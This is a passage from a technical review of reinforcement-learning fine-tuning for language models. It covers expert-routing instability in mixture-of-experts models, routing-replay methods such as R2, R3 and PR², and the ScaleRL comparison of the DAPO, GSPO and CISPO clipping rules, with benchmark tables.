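$$o = \sum_{e\in S} g_e\,E_e(h), \qquad g_e = \frac{e^{z_e}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{z_j}}$$

The weights $g_e$ change smoothly with the scores, but the set $S$ changes abruptly. Suppose $K = 2$ and the top three experts have scores of 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00. The router picks the first two and weights them 0.73 and 0.27. If an update raises the third score to 1.02, the third expert replaces the second at almost the same weight. A change of 0.02 in one score therefore changes which network produces 27% of the layer's output. The swap also alters the input to every later layer and, through attention, the processing of later tokens.

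Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, or 384 choices per token. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues report that about 10% of the experts activated for the same response change after one gradient update, or roughly 38 choices per token. The share probably depends on the training setup. In *PR²*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the same base model at the end of a GRPO run and found that at least one of a layer's eight experts had changed in 23% of cases, and two or more in 3.5%. This suggests that only about 3% or 4% of all choices changed.

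Routing noise affects both which tokens GRPO uses and how much weight each one gets. Suppose expert swaps raise a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.03. Its ratio is now 1.5, even though its advantage did not cause the change. If the response is correct, GRPO's upper clip removes the token's gradient, but if the response is wrong, the token stays in the update with 1.5 times its normal weight.

### Routing replay and GSPO's case against it

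Zheng and colleagues could not get their mixture-of-experts model to converge properly with GRPO unless they used routing replay. In this method, the training software records which experts each token activates when computing the old probabilities, then makes the updated model use the same experts. Both probabilities in the ratio then come from the same sub-networks, so the ratio reflects changes in their weights rather than in routing.

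Replay takes memory to store the routes and communication to move them between machines. It also restricts training to experts that the model's current router might no longer choose. "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" argues that GSPO makes replay unnecessary, because a mixture-of-experts model remains a competent language model whichever experts it uses, and the likelihood of a whole response therefore changes little.

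The averaging argument explains GSPO's even weights better than it explains its clipping decisions. If routing noise were independent across 10,000 tokens, averaging would shrink it by a factor of 100. But GSPO's clipping bounds are nearly 700 times narrower than those in the GRPO run, so routing changes can still determine whether GSPO clips a response.

### The token-level objective as a first-order approximation

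The Qwen team's December 2025 study, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, defends token ratios as an approximation to weighting whole responses. Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the generation software sampled a response, and $r_t = \pi_\theta/\mu$ the ratio for token $t$. The objective that the team really wants to maximize weights each response's reward by the product of its token ratios. The token-level objective uses their sum:

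$$J_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\prod_t r_t\Big], \qquad J_{\text{token}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

When every ratio $1+\delta_t$ is close enough to 1, their product is approximately $1+\sum_t\delta_t$, so it differs from the sum of the ratios approximately by a constant, whose gradient is zero.

If two tokens have ratios of 1.02 and 0.99, the product is 1.0098 and the approximation gives 1.01. If the ratios are 3 and 0.5, the product is 1.5 but the approximation gives 2.5. A single rerouted token can therefore make the approximation inaccurate.

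Zheng and colleagues conclude that the importance weight is an inherent part of the token-level objective and that dropping it breaks the approximation, but their derivation doesn't quite show this. The logarithm of $1+\delta_t$ is approximately $\delta_t$, so the sum of the log-ratios matches the product of the ratios to first order just as well, and its gradient is the REINFORCE gradient, which has no importance weight. The weight has to be justified by tokens whose ratios are not close to 1, where it corrects the next-token average from the distribution that generated the text to the one being trained.

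### Mismatch and staleness

A ratio can differ from 1 for two reasons, which Zheng and colleagues separate by inserting the old policy as the training software computes it:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{training–inference mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{policy staleness}}$$

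All probabilities here are conditional on the prompt and the preceding text. If the generation software gave a token probability 0.010 and the training software gives it 0.012 under the same weights, the difference in software contributes a factor of 1.2. If later updates raise the probability to 0.015, they contribute a factor of 1.25, and the full ratio is 1.5.

Expert routing contributes to both mismatch and staleness. Numerical differences between the training and inference programs can flip a near-tie between experts even when the weights are identical, which increases the mismatch. Updates then change the router's scores and inputs, which increases staleness. More precise arithmetic, such as the FP32 output layer in MiniMax-M1, reduces only the mismatch. Making fewer updates per batch reduces staleness but does not reduce the mismatch.

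The team's test algorithm, MiniRL, clips tokens according to staleness alone, with bounds of 0.8 and 1.27, and weights the remaining tokens by the full ratio, capped at 5. It computes the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, and does not divide the objective by response length.

### The 30B experiments

For the main runs, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on example responses and trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They deliberately created a severe mismatch between generation and training by using 8-bit numbers for the first and 16-bit numbers for the second. They tested the model on 90 competition problems, with 32 tries each. Each update took 5 to 6 GPU hours, and the study took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total.

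Making one update per batch removes staleness and leaves only the mismatch. In this setting, the policy gradient with importance correction was the most stable method and reached the highest accuracy. Without the correction, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. These runs involved no clipping or old data, so neither can explain the entropy collapse.

For the off-policy runs, the researchers kept the update size fixed and generated 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 responses at a time, enough for two, four or eight updates. With two and four updates, leaving out either clipping or routing replay made training collapse early and lowered peak accuracy. Stable runs reached similar peaks, whether on-policy or off-policy. In a separate test, a small Qwen3Next model also reached similar final accuracy with each of three sets of fine-tuning examples, taken from different frontier models. The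 researchers conclude that stability matters more than the starting point, at least for runs as long as these.

The two forms of replay in these experiments differ in which program supplies the routes. Vanilla routing replay (R2), the method from the GSPO paper, records routes in the training software. Rollout routing replay (R3) records them in the generation software and makes the training software use them when it computes the old probabilities and during the updates. R2 therefore removes routing changes from the staleness factor, and R3 removes them from both factors.

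Both methods introduce a bias, because the policy being optimized is no longer the one that the model would follow with its own router:

| Method | Source of the routes | First update on a batch | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | training software, old weights | router's own choice | forced route |
| R3 | generation software, old weights | forced route | forced route |

R2 did better with two updates per batch, and R3 did better with four and eight. When the data were most stale, R2 could not keep training stable. Zheng and colleagues suggest that R2 does better with two updates because half of its updates are free of bias, which outweighs R3's closer match between the programs. With eight updates, only one in eight is free of bias. In on-policy training, R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve accuracy, and it did not stabilize the run without importance correction.

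### How far the December study revises the GSPO paper

The later study drops GSPO's premise that the unit of optimization must match the unit of reward, but it does not test GSPO. Its on-policy runs show that token-level weights don't necessarily make a mixture-of-experts model collapse, even with long responses and no replay.

All the runs used token-level weights, and a footnote says that clipping whole responses is left to future work. The finding that off-policy training needs routing replay therefore applies only to token-level methods, and it agrees with the GSPO paper's earlier result for GRPO. It remained unclear whether GSPO can work without replay.

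The study bears more directly on CISPO. MiniRL without clipping keeps every token's gradient and caps its weight at 5, which makes it close to CISPO with the same cap, apart from the normalization and the denominator of the ratio. That version collapsed with two and four updates per batch, even with R2. MiniMax used CISPO to train M1, also a mixture-of-experts model, with 16 updates per batch, so the collapse doesn't rule CISPO out for such models, but it suggests that CISPO's success depends on details that differ between the two setups.

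### R3 and its comparison with GSPO

Ma, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi introduced R3 in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). They first measured how much routing differs between the inference and training software when both run the same weights. They generated about 20 million tokens with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then passed the text through the training software. About 10% of routers chose a different set of experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

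This 10% overstates the difference when compared with the GSPO paper's figure, because it counts a router if any of its eight choices differed, and most of them still agreed. On average, about 6 of a token's 384 choices differed, or 1.6%. Differences were most common in mathematical text, where nearly 17 choices differed for the digit 0, and they increased with depth until layer 36.

Even this small share has a measurable effect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs' token distributions was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Replaying the routes reduced the divergence to 0.00075, and the fraction of tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two fell more than tenfold.

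R3 fixes only the identity of the experts. If $S_{\text{gen}}$ is the set that the generation software chose, the weight of each of its members is

$$g_e = \frac{e^{z_e}}{\sum_{j\in S_{\text{gen}}} e^{z_j}}$$

with scores $z$ from the model in training. The router can therefore still learn how to weight the recorded experts, but experts outside the set receive no gradient from that token.

Ma and colleagues trained three versions of the 30B model on about 100,000 mathematics problems, with 2,048 responses per batch. GRPO used clip-higher, and GSPO used the Qwen team's bounds. Some runs added truncated importance sampling (TIS), which weights each token by the mismatch between the two programs, here up to a cap of 2. The table gives the best average over four benchmarks during 180 training steps:

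| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Average (%) | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | step 120 |
| | 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | none |
| | 8 | GRPO + R3 | 68.1 | none |
| | 8 | GSPO + R3 | 69.0 | none |
| Reasoning-tuned | 4 | GSPO | 74.6 | step 90 |
| | 4 | GRPO + R3 | 77.0 | none |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | step 60 |
| | 1 | GRPO + TIS | 66.2 | step 105 |
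| | 1 | GRPO + R3 | 71.8 | none |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.7 | step 105 |
| | 1 | GRPO + TIS | 69.2 | none |
| | 1 | GRPO + R3 | 70.7 | none |

GSPO's claim to have fundamentally resolved the routing problem is too strong, though the instruction-tuned runs with eight updates partly support it. In those runs, GSPO remained stable without replay while GRPO collapsed, and it finished only 1.3 points behind GRPO with R3. But adding R3 to GSPO in the same setting raised accuracy by 2.2 points, and GSPO collapsed on the reasoning-tuned model.

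A matched comparison in *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on training with old data, supports a similar conclusion. GSPO's best accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.3% without R3 and 34.0% with it when the data were one model version old, and 31.5% and 33.1% when the data were eight versions old. Each gain is about half a problem on a 30-problem test, and the paper cautions that the gains don't establish that better routing was the cause.

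R3 also helped outside mathematics. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to fix software bugs over many turns, plain GRPO peaked at 31.8% on SWE-bench Verified and collapsed after about 90 steps. With R3, training remained stable and the model reached 38.6%.

They also froze the router's weights, which did not prevent a collapse at about step 120. Routing can still change when the router is frozen, because its inputs from earlier layers change and numerical differences can flip a near-tie between experts.

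The overhead that the GSPO paper criticized in replay turned out to be modest. R3 slowed training by 3.45%. Recording 384 expert choices per token takes 768 bytes, which adds up to at most 48 GB for a full batch, or 1.5 GB on each of 32 machines. The records can stay in ordinary memory until the training software uses them.

Replay becomes more complicated when a system pauses a long response, updates the model and lets the new version finish the text. By default, the new version reprocesses the first part and may route it differently. The first part was generated with the old routes, but the second part was generated after the first had been reprocessed with the new ones. A single pass through the training software can't use both sets of routes for the first part. Ma and colleagues describe three consistent solutions. The system can train on the two parts separately, which takes extra computation;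 replay the old routes when it reprocesses the text, which is hard to implement; or keep the old internal states, which may make the rest of the response worse.

The R3 paper's large gains with one update per batch contradict the Qwen team's finding of no gain. Zheng and colleagues note that the R3 runs were short and generated text with 16-bit numbers, a milder test than their own 8-bit setup. The Qwen team also added R3 to a method that already corrected for the mismatch. Against the corrected baseline in the R3 paper, R3's gain falls from 9.0 to 1.5 points on the base model and from 9.6 to 5.6 on the instruction-tuned one. Combining TIS with R3 gave lower averages than R3 alone on both models.

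### Weighting responses by router shift

In the same month as R3, Microsoft researchers proposed leaving the routes alone and reducing the influence of text whose routing had changed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, call the method Router-Shift Policy Optimization (RSPO). For each token, it looks up the $K$ experts that the old policy used in each of $L$ layers and compares their routing probabilities $\rho$ before and after the update:

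$$\gamma_t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\log\rho^{(l)}_{\text{new}}(e_k)-\log\rho^{(l)}_{\text{old}}(e_k)\big|\right)$$

If the routing is unchanged, $\gamma_t$ is 1. If the routing probabilities move by 10% on average, it is about 0.9. RSPO also sets a floor on $\gamma_t$. Floors of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, but a floor of 0.2 let it suppress too much of the learning signal. RSPO treats $\gamma_t$ as a constant because, on a small test model, training collapsed after about 40 steps when gradients flowed through it.

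RSPO clips individual tokens but, like GSPO, combines their ratios into a geometric mean, so $\gamma_t$ scales the whole response and not just the token whose route changed. The published formula also raises $\gamma_t$ to the sign of the advantage, which puts it in the denominator for wrong responses and increases their weight. The code in the paper appears to multiply by $\gamma_t$ for both correct and wrong responses, which fits the stated aim.

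On Qwen3-30B-A3B with two updates per batch, RSPO averaged 77.1% over five mathematics benchmarks. GSPO and GMPO, a geometric-mean method with token clipping, both averaged 76.4%. GRPO averaged 71.5%, below the untrained model's 74.2%. RSPO also kept entropy higher than the other methods. Its 0.7-point lead over GSPO is too small to establish that router weighting improves on GSPO, but its 5.6-point lead over GRPO is large.

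Zhang and colleagues also tried freezing the router, copying the old router's scores, and replaying its expert choices. None of these improved stability enough in their tests. Their model had only 385 million parameters and used one expert per layer, so this is weak evidence against replay in a model that combines eight experts.

### Predicting routes before they go stale

Replay keeps using the routes recorded at the start of a batch, no matter how much the router changes during the updates. Experts that only the updated router would select get no gradient from the replayed tokens. Dong and colleagues call this router staleness and try to reduce it by recording the route the router is likely to select a few updates later.

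Their method, predictive routing replay (PR²), adds a small linear predictor $W_p$ to each router. When the system records routes, the predictor shifts the old scores, and the method keeps the top experts under the shifted distribution:

$$\hat\rho = \operatorname{softmax}(z_{\text{old}} + h_{\text{old}}W_p)$$

The updates then replay these experts without using the predictor. From the second update on, the system also trains the predictor to bring $\hat\rho$ closer to the current router's distribution. The predictor starts at zero, so the first batch is ordinary replay. What the predictor learns takes effect on the next batch.

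The paper proves that replay's gradient error is at most $2M$ times the staleness, where $M$ is the largest possible gradient for a token. This bound is weak for actual routes because a change in any layer makes the whole route count as different. If each layer's routing independently has an 8.5% chance of changing, only about 1.4% of tokens keep the same route through all 48 layers. The paper therefore derives a second bound for a softened version of routing, which motivates the predictor's training loss but does not cover the hard selection that the model uses.

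In their main test, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on the *DAPO* problems with 512 responses per batch. PR³ is the same predictor applied to R3. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO + R2 | GRPO + PR² | GRPO + R3 | GRPO + PR³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 46.8 | 42.1 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 46.2 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
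| 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 40.0 |

Prediction improved both kinds of replay at every setting. The gain over R3, between 2.3 and 3.3 points, is better supported than the gain over R2 because those scores are averages over three random seeds. R3 also beat R2 with only two updates, whereas the Qwen team had found R2 better in that case. GSPO and GRPO with R2 scored about the same overall, although only the GSPO runs included a small penalty for distance from a reference model.

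Fresher routes probably do not account for the whole gain over R2. In the runs with two updates, the share of layers with no changed expert rose only from 88.8% to 91.5%, while accuracy rose by 9 points. The baselines were also weak. GRPO with R2 reached at most 35.7% on AIME 2024, whereas Karaman and colleagues had reached 45.8% from the same base model with DAPO and 16 updates per batch. On two smaller models, the gains over R2 were only 1.2 to 3.4 points (Moonlight-16B-A3B) and under a point (OLMoE-1B-7B).

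PR² needs little extra computation, but training the predictor requires the router's old inputs and scores. The method stores these for only 2,000 tokens of each response, but they still take up 453 MB per response on the 30B model, or about 230 GB for a batch. The routes take up 25 MB per response.

### Dropping the responses whose routes moved most

In *Router Drift Control*, a more recent alternative, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) abandon replay. They object that it gives no gradient to experts that the current router chooses but the recorded route omits. They prove that the resulting bias can be nonzero, but not that it is large. For each response, their method compares how often each expert was used during generation and in training. It drops the 8% of responses with the largest difference among those of similar length, and trains on the rest using the router's own choices. Because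 the method compares only total usage, it misses cases in which two tokens exchange experts.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with 8-bit generation and compared the method, combined with TIS, with TIS alone and with R3. In the asynchronous runs, generation and training continued in parallel, so the data could come from earlier model versions. The table shows the best AIME 2025 accuracy during training:

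| Updates per batch | GRPO (%) | R3 (%) | TIS (%) | TIS + drift filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| 16 | 40.0 | 48.7 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Asynchronous | 50.7 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 59.6 |

TIS beat R3 in every row, the opposite of the result in the R3 paper. The lower precision during generation may explain this, because it creates errors that matching the routes can't remove. The documentation for a training framework, *Miles v0.1* (2026), also warns that R3 may have only a limited effect in asynchronous training, where many other factors make the two policies differ.

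The filter's lead over TIS grew from 1.1 points with one update to 4.3 points with 16 updates, as expected if the filter removes responses with stale routes. Its lead over R3 is less informative, because Jin and colleagues tested R3 without TIS and did not test the Qwen team's stable off-policy recipe, which combined R3 with importance correction and clipping.

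## The three rules compared at large scale: the ScaleRL study

A short training run can favor the wrong clipping rule, because a rule that learns quickly may level off at a lower accuracy than one that starts slowly. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a Meta-led team (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop a way to predict where a run will level off. They tested the DAPO, GSPO and CISPO losses (training objectives, including their clipping rules) in one system on the same dense model with 8 billion parameters. They combined the settings that did best into a recipe named ScaleRL, which uses CISPO.

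### Fitting a ceiling to a training run

The model had already learned from written reasoning examples. It then trained on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 768 responses per update, 16 for each of 48 prompts. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems and measured mean accuracy on them every 100 steps, with 16 tries per problem. To the accuracy $R$ after $C$ GPU-hours they fitted the curve

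$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling, the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A run with a larger $B$ gets close to its ceiling sooner, so the researchers use $B$ as a measure of efficiency.

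For the finished recipe, the fit gave $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU-hours. With these values, a run reaches 65% of its total gain after 3,500 GPU-hours, 90% after 8,000 and 97% after 16,000.

A power law is the more usual choice for such curves, but it predicted poorly here. The team's longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and leveled off at an accuracy of about 0.65. A power law fitted to the first half of that run, excluding the earliest steps, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, while the saturating curve predicted 0.645.

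To find out how much $A$ varies by chance, Khatri and colleagues trained the finished recipe three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015, so they treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise. That margin comes from long runs of a stable recipe and is probably too narrow for shorter, less stable runs, including those that compared the three losses.

### GSPO and CISPO above DAPO

The first comparison started from a baseline that resembled GRPO with clip-higher and had no penalty for distance from a reference model. Generation and training ran in parallel on separate machines. The generation machines switched to each new version of the weights as soon as it was ready, even mid-response, and the training machines could get at most eight updates ahead.

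In this system, GSPO and CISPO both reached clearly higher accuracy ceilings than DAPO. CISPO's accuracy rose almost linearly for a long time and ended slightly above GSPO's, so the researchers chose CISPO.

The ceilings in this comparison are less certain than those of the finished recipe because the runs were short. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, once more than 10% of its responses were hitting the length limit. With DAPO's upper bound at 1.26, it stayed stable until about 5,000 GPU-hours, and with CISPO until about 7,000. The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when accuracy rises fast and irregularly. With one measurement every 100 steps, that leaves roughly 13 to 23 data points for estimating DAPO's ceiling. CISPO had more, but its curve was still almost straight, so it gives little information about where it will flatten.

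Two later papers raise the same problem with the method in general. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably without a run long enough to reach it. In that paper's experiments, the data were sufficient to fit the full curve only for a model with 20 million parameters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the saturating curve with one that has no ceiling at all:

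$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Both fitted the training data closely, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in programming and planning.

Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of training and checked the predictions at 16,000. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and checked it at 100,000. These checks support using the curve to predict results when compute doubles. Estimating the ceiling $A$ requires extrapolating much further, so a difference in $A$ between two short runs is weaker evidence than a measured difference in accuracy.

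### How much the clipping bounds matter

Under DAPO's loss, raising the upper clipping bound first raised the fitted ceiling and then lowered it. The researchers chose a bound of 1.26 for their version of the DAPO recipe. Most other settings in the study mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. Because this bound changed the ceiling itself, longer training may not make up for a poor choice of value.

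CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8 on the importance weight and no lower bound. All three caps are far above the ratios of most tokens, so they probably affected few updates. DAPO's bound is much closer to 1, so many more tokens can reach it. The result means that a developer can choose a loose cap without much tuning, but it doesn't show that a tight cap is safe. Karaman and colleagues saw training fail when the cap for wrong responses was close to 1.

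On the 8B model, GSPO worked poorly with the bounds the Qwen team had published but did well with bounds ten times as wide. Raising the upper bound further, from 0.004 to 0.005, gave a slightly better result. Wang and colleagues also found that GSPO's results depended on the width of its bounds when they trained agents on household tasks. Narrowing the bounds from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the success rate by 3.4 points, but narrowing them again to 0.0001 lowered it by 9.9 points.

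The difference from Qwen's results probably comes from the denominator of the ratio. Khatri and colleagues used probabilities from the generation software, so the training–inference mismatch moves GSPO's ratio away from 1 before any update. For Qwen3-8B, another dense model, Ma and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.00064 nats per token between the training and generation software. At that size, a typical response starts at a ratio of about 0.9994, below Qwen's lower bound of 0.9997, so GSPO would drop most wrong responses from the start. A lower bound of 0.997 is low enough to avoid this.

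It is also unclear which ratio the study used. Its formula for GSPO divides the probability of the whole response under one model by its probability under the other, without taking the root that normalizes for length. With this ratio, bounds of 0.003 and 0.004 would be extremely tight. A 10,000-token response would exceed the upper bound if its tokens became, on average, 0.00004% more likely. The researchers describe their bounds as adjustments of Qwen's, so they probably normalized the ratio in their code and left the root out of the formula. If they did not normalize it, their GSPO results would apply to a different method.

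### GSPO runs that diverged

GSPO was robust to small changes in its bounds once they had the right order of magnitude, but several times its accuracy dropped suddenly in the middle of a run. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint let the 8B model recover, but repeated restarts failed on Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts. The researchers looked for a bug in their implementation and found none.

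CISPO trained Scout for 7,100 steps without such trouble. The researchers fitted a curve with a ceiling of 0.710 to the first 16,000 of 45,000 GPU-hours, and Scout's later accuracy followed it. Scout matched the 8B model's accuracy using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning.

This is nearly the reverse of what the Qwen team reported, since it had designed GSPO to keep mixture-of-experts models stable. The wider bounds may be part of the explanation. At an upper bound of 1.004, a 10,000-token response can become about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times as likely before GSPO drops it, compared with 55 times at Qwen's 1.0004. Bounds wide enough to tolerate the mismatch may therefore have let through responses that had drifted too far. No experiment in the study separates the effect of the bounds from that of other differences, such as the model and the parallel generation.

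### Why DAPO's lower ceiling disappeared

After choosing the best settings one by one, Khatri and colleagues tested the finished recipe by reverting one setting at a time. Each of these leave-one-out runs took 16,000 GPU-hours. When they switched from CISPO back to DAPO's loss, the ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin, although the first comparison had shown a large gap between the two.

CISPO and DAPO still differed in efficiency. When the researchers refitted the runs with a shared ceiling, $B$ was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. If both runs had the same midpoint, DAPO would need about 16% more compute than CISPO to reach 90% of its total gain. Even this difference is uncertain, because the researchers could not estimate an error margin for $B$. In another experiment, they varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the batch size fixed. They described the curves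 as essentially unchanged, although the fitted $B$ ranged from 1.92 to 2.44. Those fits did not share a ceiling, which makes $B$ vary more.

The numerical precision of the output layer may best explain why the gap disappeared. When Khatri and colleagues changed only their baseline's output layer, giving it the 32-bit (FP32) precision that MiniMax had used for M1, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This matched the ceiling of the finished recipe, even though the baseline still used DAPO's clipping rule.

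In the finished recipe, however, reverting the FP32 change made little difference on the 8B model. Together, the two sets of runs cover all four combinations of loss and precision:

| Output layer | DAPO's clipping | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 0.52 (baseline) | within 0.02 of the finished recipe |
| FP32 | 0.61 (baseline); within 0.02 of the finished recipe | 0.61 (finished recipe) |

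Only the combination of DAPO's clipping and lower precision had a clearly lower ceiling. The runs in the table also differed in other settings, so this is not a proper factorial experiment. Still, the results suggest that the first comparison measured each loss's robustness to numerical errors more than how well its clipping rule works when the probabilities are accurate.

This fits how the losses work. Numerical errors can make DAPO drop a token before any update, whereas CISPO only gives it a slightly wrong weight, so more precise arithmetic makes DAPO's clipping less harmful. DAPO's best upper bound may also depend on precision, since a looser bound leaves more room for numerical errors. The study does not test this by sweeping the bound with and without FP32.

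Some models still benefit from more precise arithmetic when trained with CISPO. The finished recipe did better on Scout with FP32 than without it, and MiniMax needed the same fix for M1, which it trained with CISPO.

Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully tuned DAPO can reach a ceiling similar to CISPO's. They prefer CISPO because it is easier to tune and more efficient, and because a component that looks redundant in one setup can prevent instability in another. These are reasonable grounds for using CISPO by default. But their ICLR slides still list both the change from DAPO or GRPO to CISPO and the use of FP32 among the choices that raise the ceiling. The leave-one-out runs do not support treating these as two separate gains on the 8B model.

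The study's comparisons of complete recipes can't settle the question either. ScaleRL reached a higher ceiling than the team's versions of the recipes from DeepSeek, DAPO, MiniMax and Mistral, but each recipe combines a loss with other choices. MiniMax's, for instance, uses both CISPO and the FP32 output layer.

### Equal entropy, different accuracy

The study also bears on whether entropy determines accuracy. Khatri and colleagues tracked entropy on the held-out problems while varying the batch size, response length, model size and number of tasks, and entropy fell in every case. The final recipe, which uses CISPO as its loss, still kept improving over very long runs.

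Two of the runs differed only in batch size, with 768 and 2,048 responses per update. Their entropy was nearly the same at each step, but the larger-batch run did better on benchmark problems throughout training. Its fitted ceiling on the held-out problems was 0.645, compared with 0.610 for the smaller-batch run. It needed about 10,900 GPU-hours to make half of its gain, more than four times as many as the smaller-batch run.

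Cui and colleagues fitted a law under which a given model trained on given data has one accuracy for each level of entropy. The batch-size result is a clear exception, because the two runs had indistinguishable entropy curves but different accuracies. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in each update, which can make the model more accurate without changing how quickly its entropy falls.

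Khatri and colleagues go further and conclude that maintaining higher entropy does not by itself improve generalization. These two runs can't show that, because their entropy didn't differ. The researchers also didn't publish entropy curves for the three losses, so we can't tell whether CISPO's outputs were more or less varied than DAPO's. The study's main measure, mean accuracy over 16 tries, would barely reveal a loss of variety.

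The study's other main limitation is its narrow range of models and tasks. All the systematic loss comparisons used one 8B model trained on mathematics. The researchers also trained ScaleRL on mathematics and programming together, and both accuracy curves followed their fits, but they did not repeat the loss comparison on that mixture. They ran most settings only once. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes the curves smoother but less informative about performance elsewhere.

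### Later comparisons by other groups

CISPO's advantage over DAPO-style clipping has mostly held up on dense models that solve mathematics problems without tools. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules, including GRPO with clip-higher, CISPO and DPPO, on the *DAPO* problems. DPPO comes from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

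DPPO limits the change in the next-token distribution instead of the sampled token's ratio. Qi and colleagues point out that a token falling from probability 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, so the usual lower bound does not stop it, even though almost a fifth of the probability has moved to other tokens. DPPO removes a token's gradient only if the estimated change in the distribution exceeds a limit and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1.

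The scores are averages over three years of AIME problems, with 16 tries per problem:

| Model | GRPO with clip-higher (%) | CISPO (%) | DPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.0 | 29.6 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.2 | collapsed | 49.2 |

CISPO beat clip-higher on all three dense models, by up to 5.6 points, and was slightly ahead of DPPO. On the mixture-of-experts model, it collapsed partway through training. This may have happened because CISPO keeps applying a token's gradient however far the distribution has moved, which Qi and colleagues had already criticized. DPPO's score on the same model suggests that some limit is useful there.

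The collapse may have had other causes. The mixture-of-experts run allowed responses twice as long as the other runs and sampled twice as many per prompt. Mao and colleagues took CISPO's settings from the original paper, but MiniMax never published its cap, so the value they used is unclear. Shen and colleagues also saw CISPO collapse on this base model, whereas the runs on Scout and MiniMax-M1 were stable. These results don't rule out CISPO for mixture-of-experts models, but they make the stable Scout run a poor guide to how CISPO will behave in another system.

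The ranking changes for agents. Wang and colleagues searched for good settings for each method separately. In their experiments, GSPO succeeded on 78.6% of the household tasks in ALFWorld and GRPO on 62.4%, while CISPO collapsed. On WebShop, a simulated online store, GSPO reached 72.5%, GRPO 57.7% and CISPO 54.7%. GSPO was slightly behind GRPO only on the Sokoban puzzle.

The same researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base to solve mathematics problems with tools. On their AIME test, GSPO's pass@4 was 51.3%, GRPO's was 50.0% and CISPO's was 36.5%. On AIME 2025, GSPO led with 38.0%, and the other two scored about 31%. CISPO's weakness in this study therefore extended to mathematics as well as household tasks and puzzles. The researchers' formula puts a lower bound on CISPO's weight, but MiniMax and Khatri and colleagues did not use one, so the result may not apply to those versions of the rule.

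Other results show little difference between the rules. *LongR* (2026) compares DAPO, CISPO and GSPO by using the same recipe to train 4B and 8B models on questions about long documents. CISPO and GSPO each raised scores on the LongBench v2 benchmark by 8.25 to 8.75 points over the fine-tuned starting models, and DAPO did about as well. CISPO was best on medium-length texts with the 8B model, and GSPO was best on the hardest questions at both model sizes. The researchers kept DAPO as their default because its overall results were the strongest and most even.

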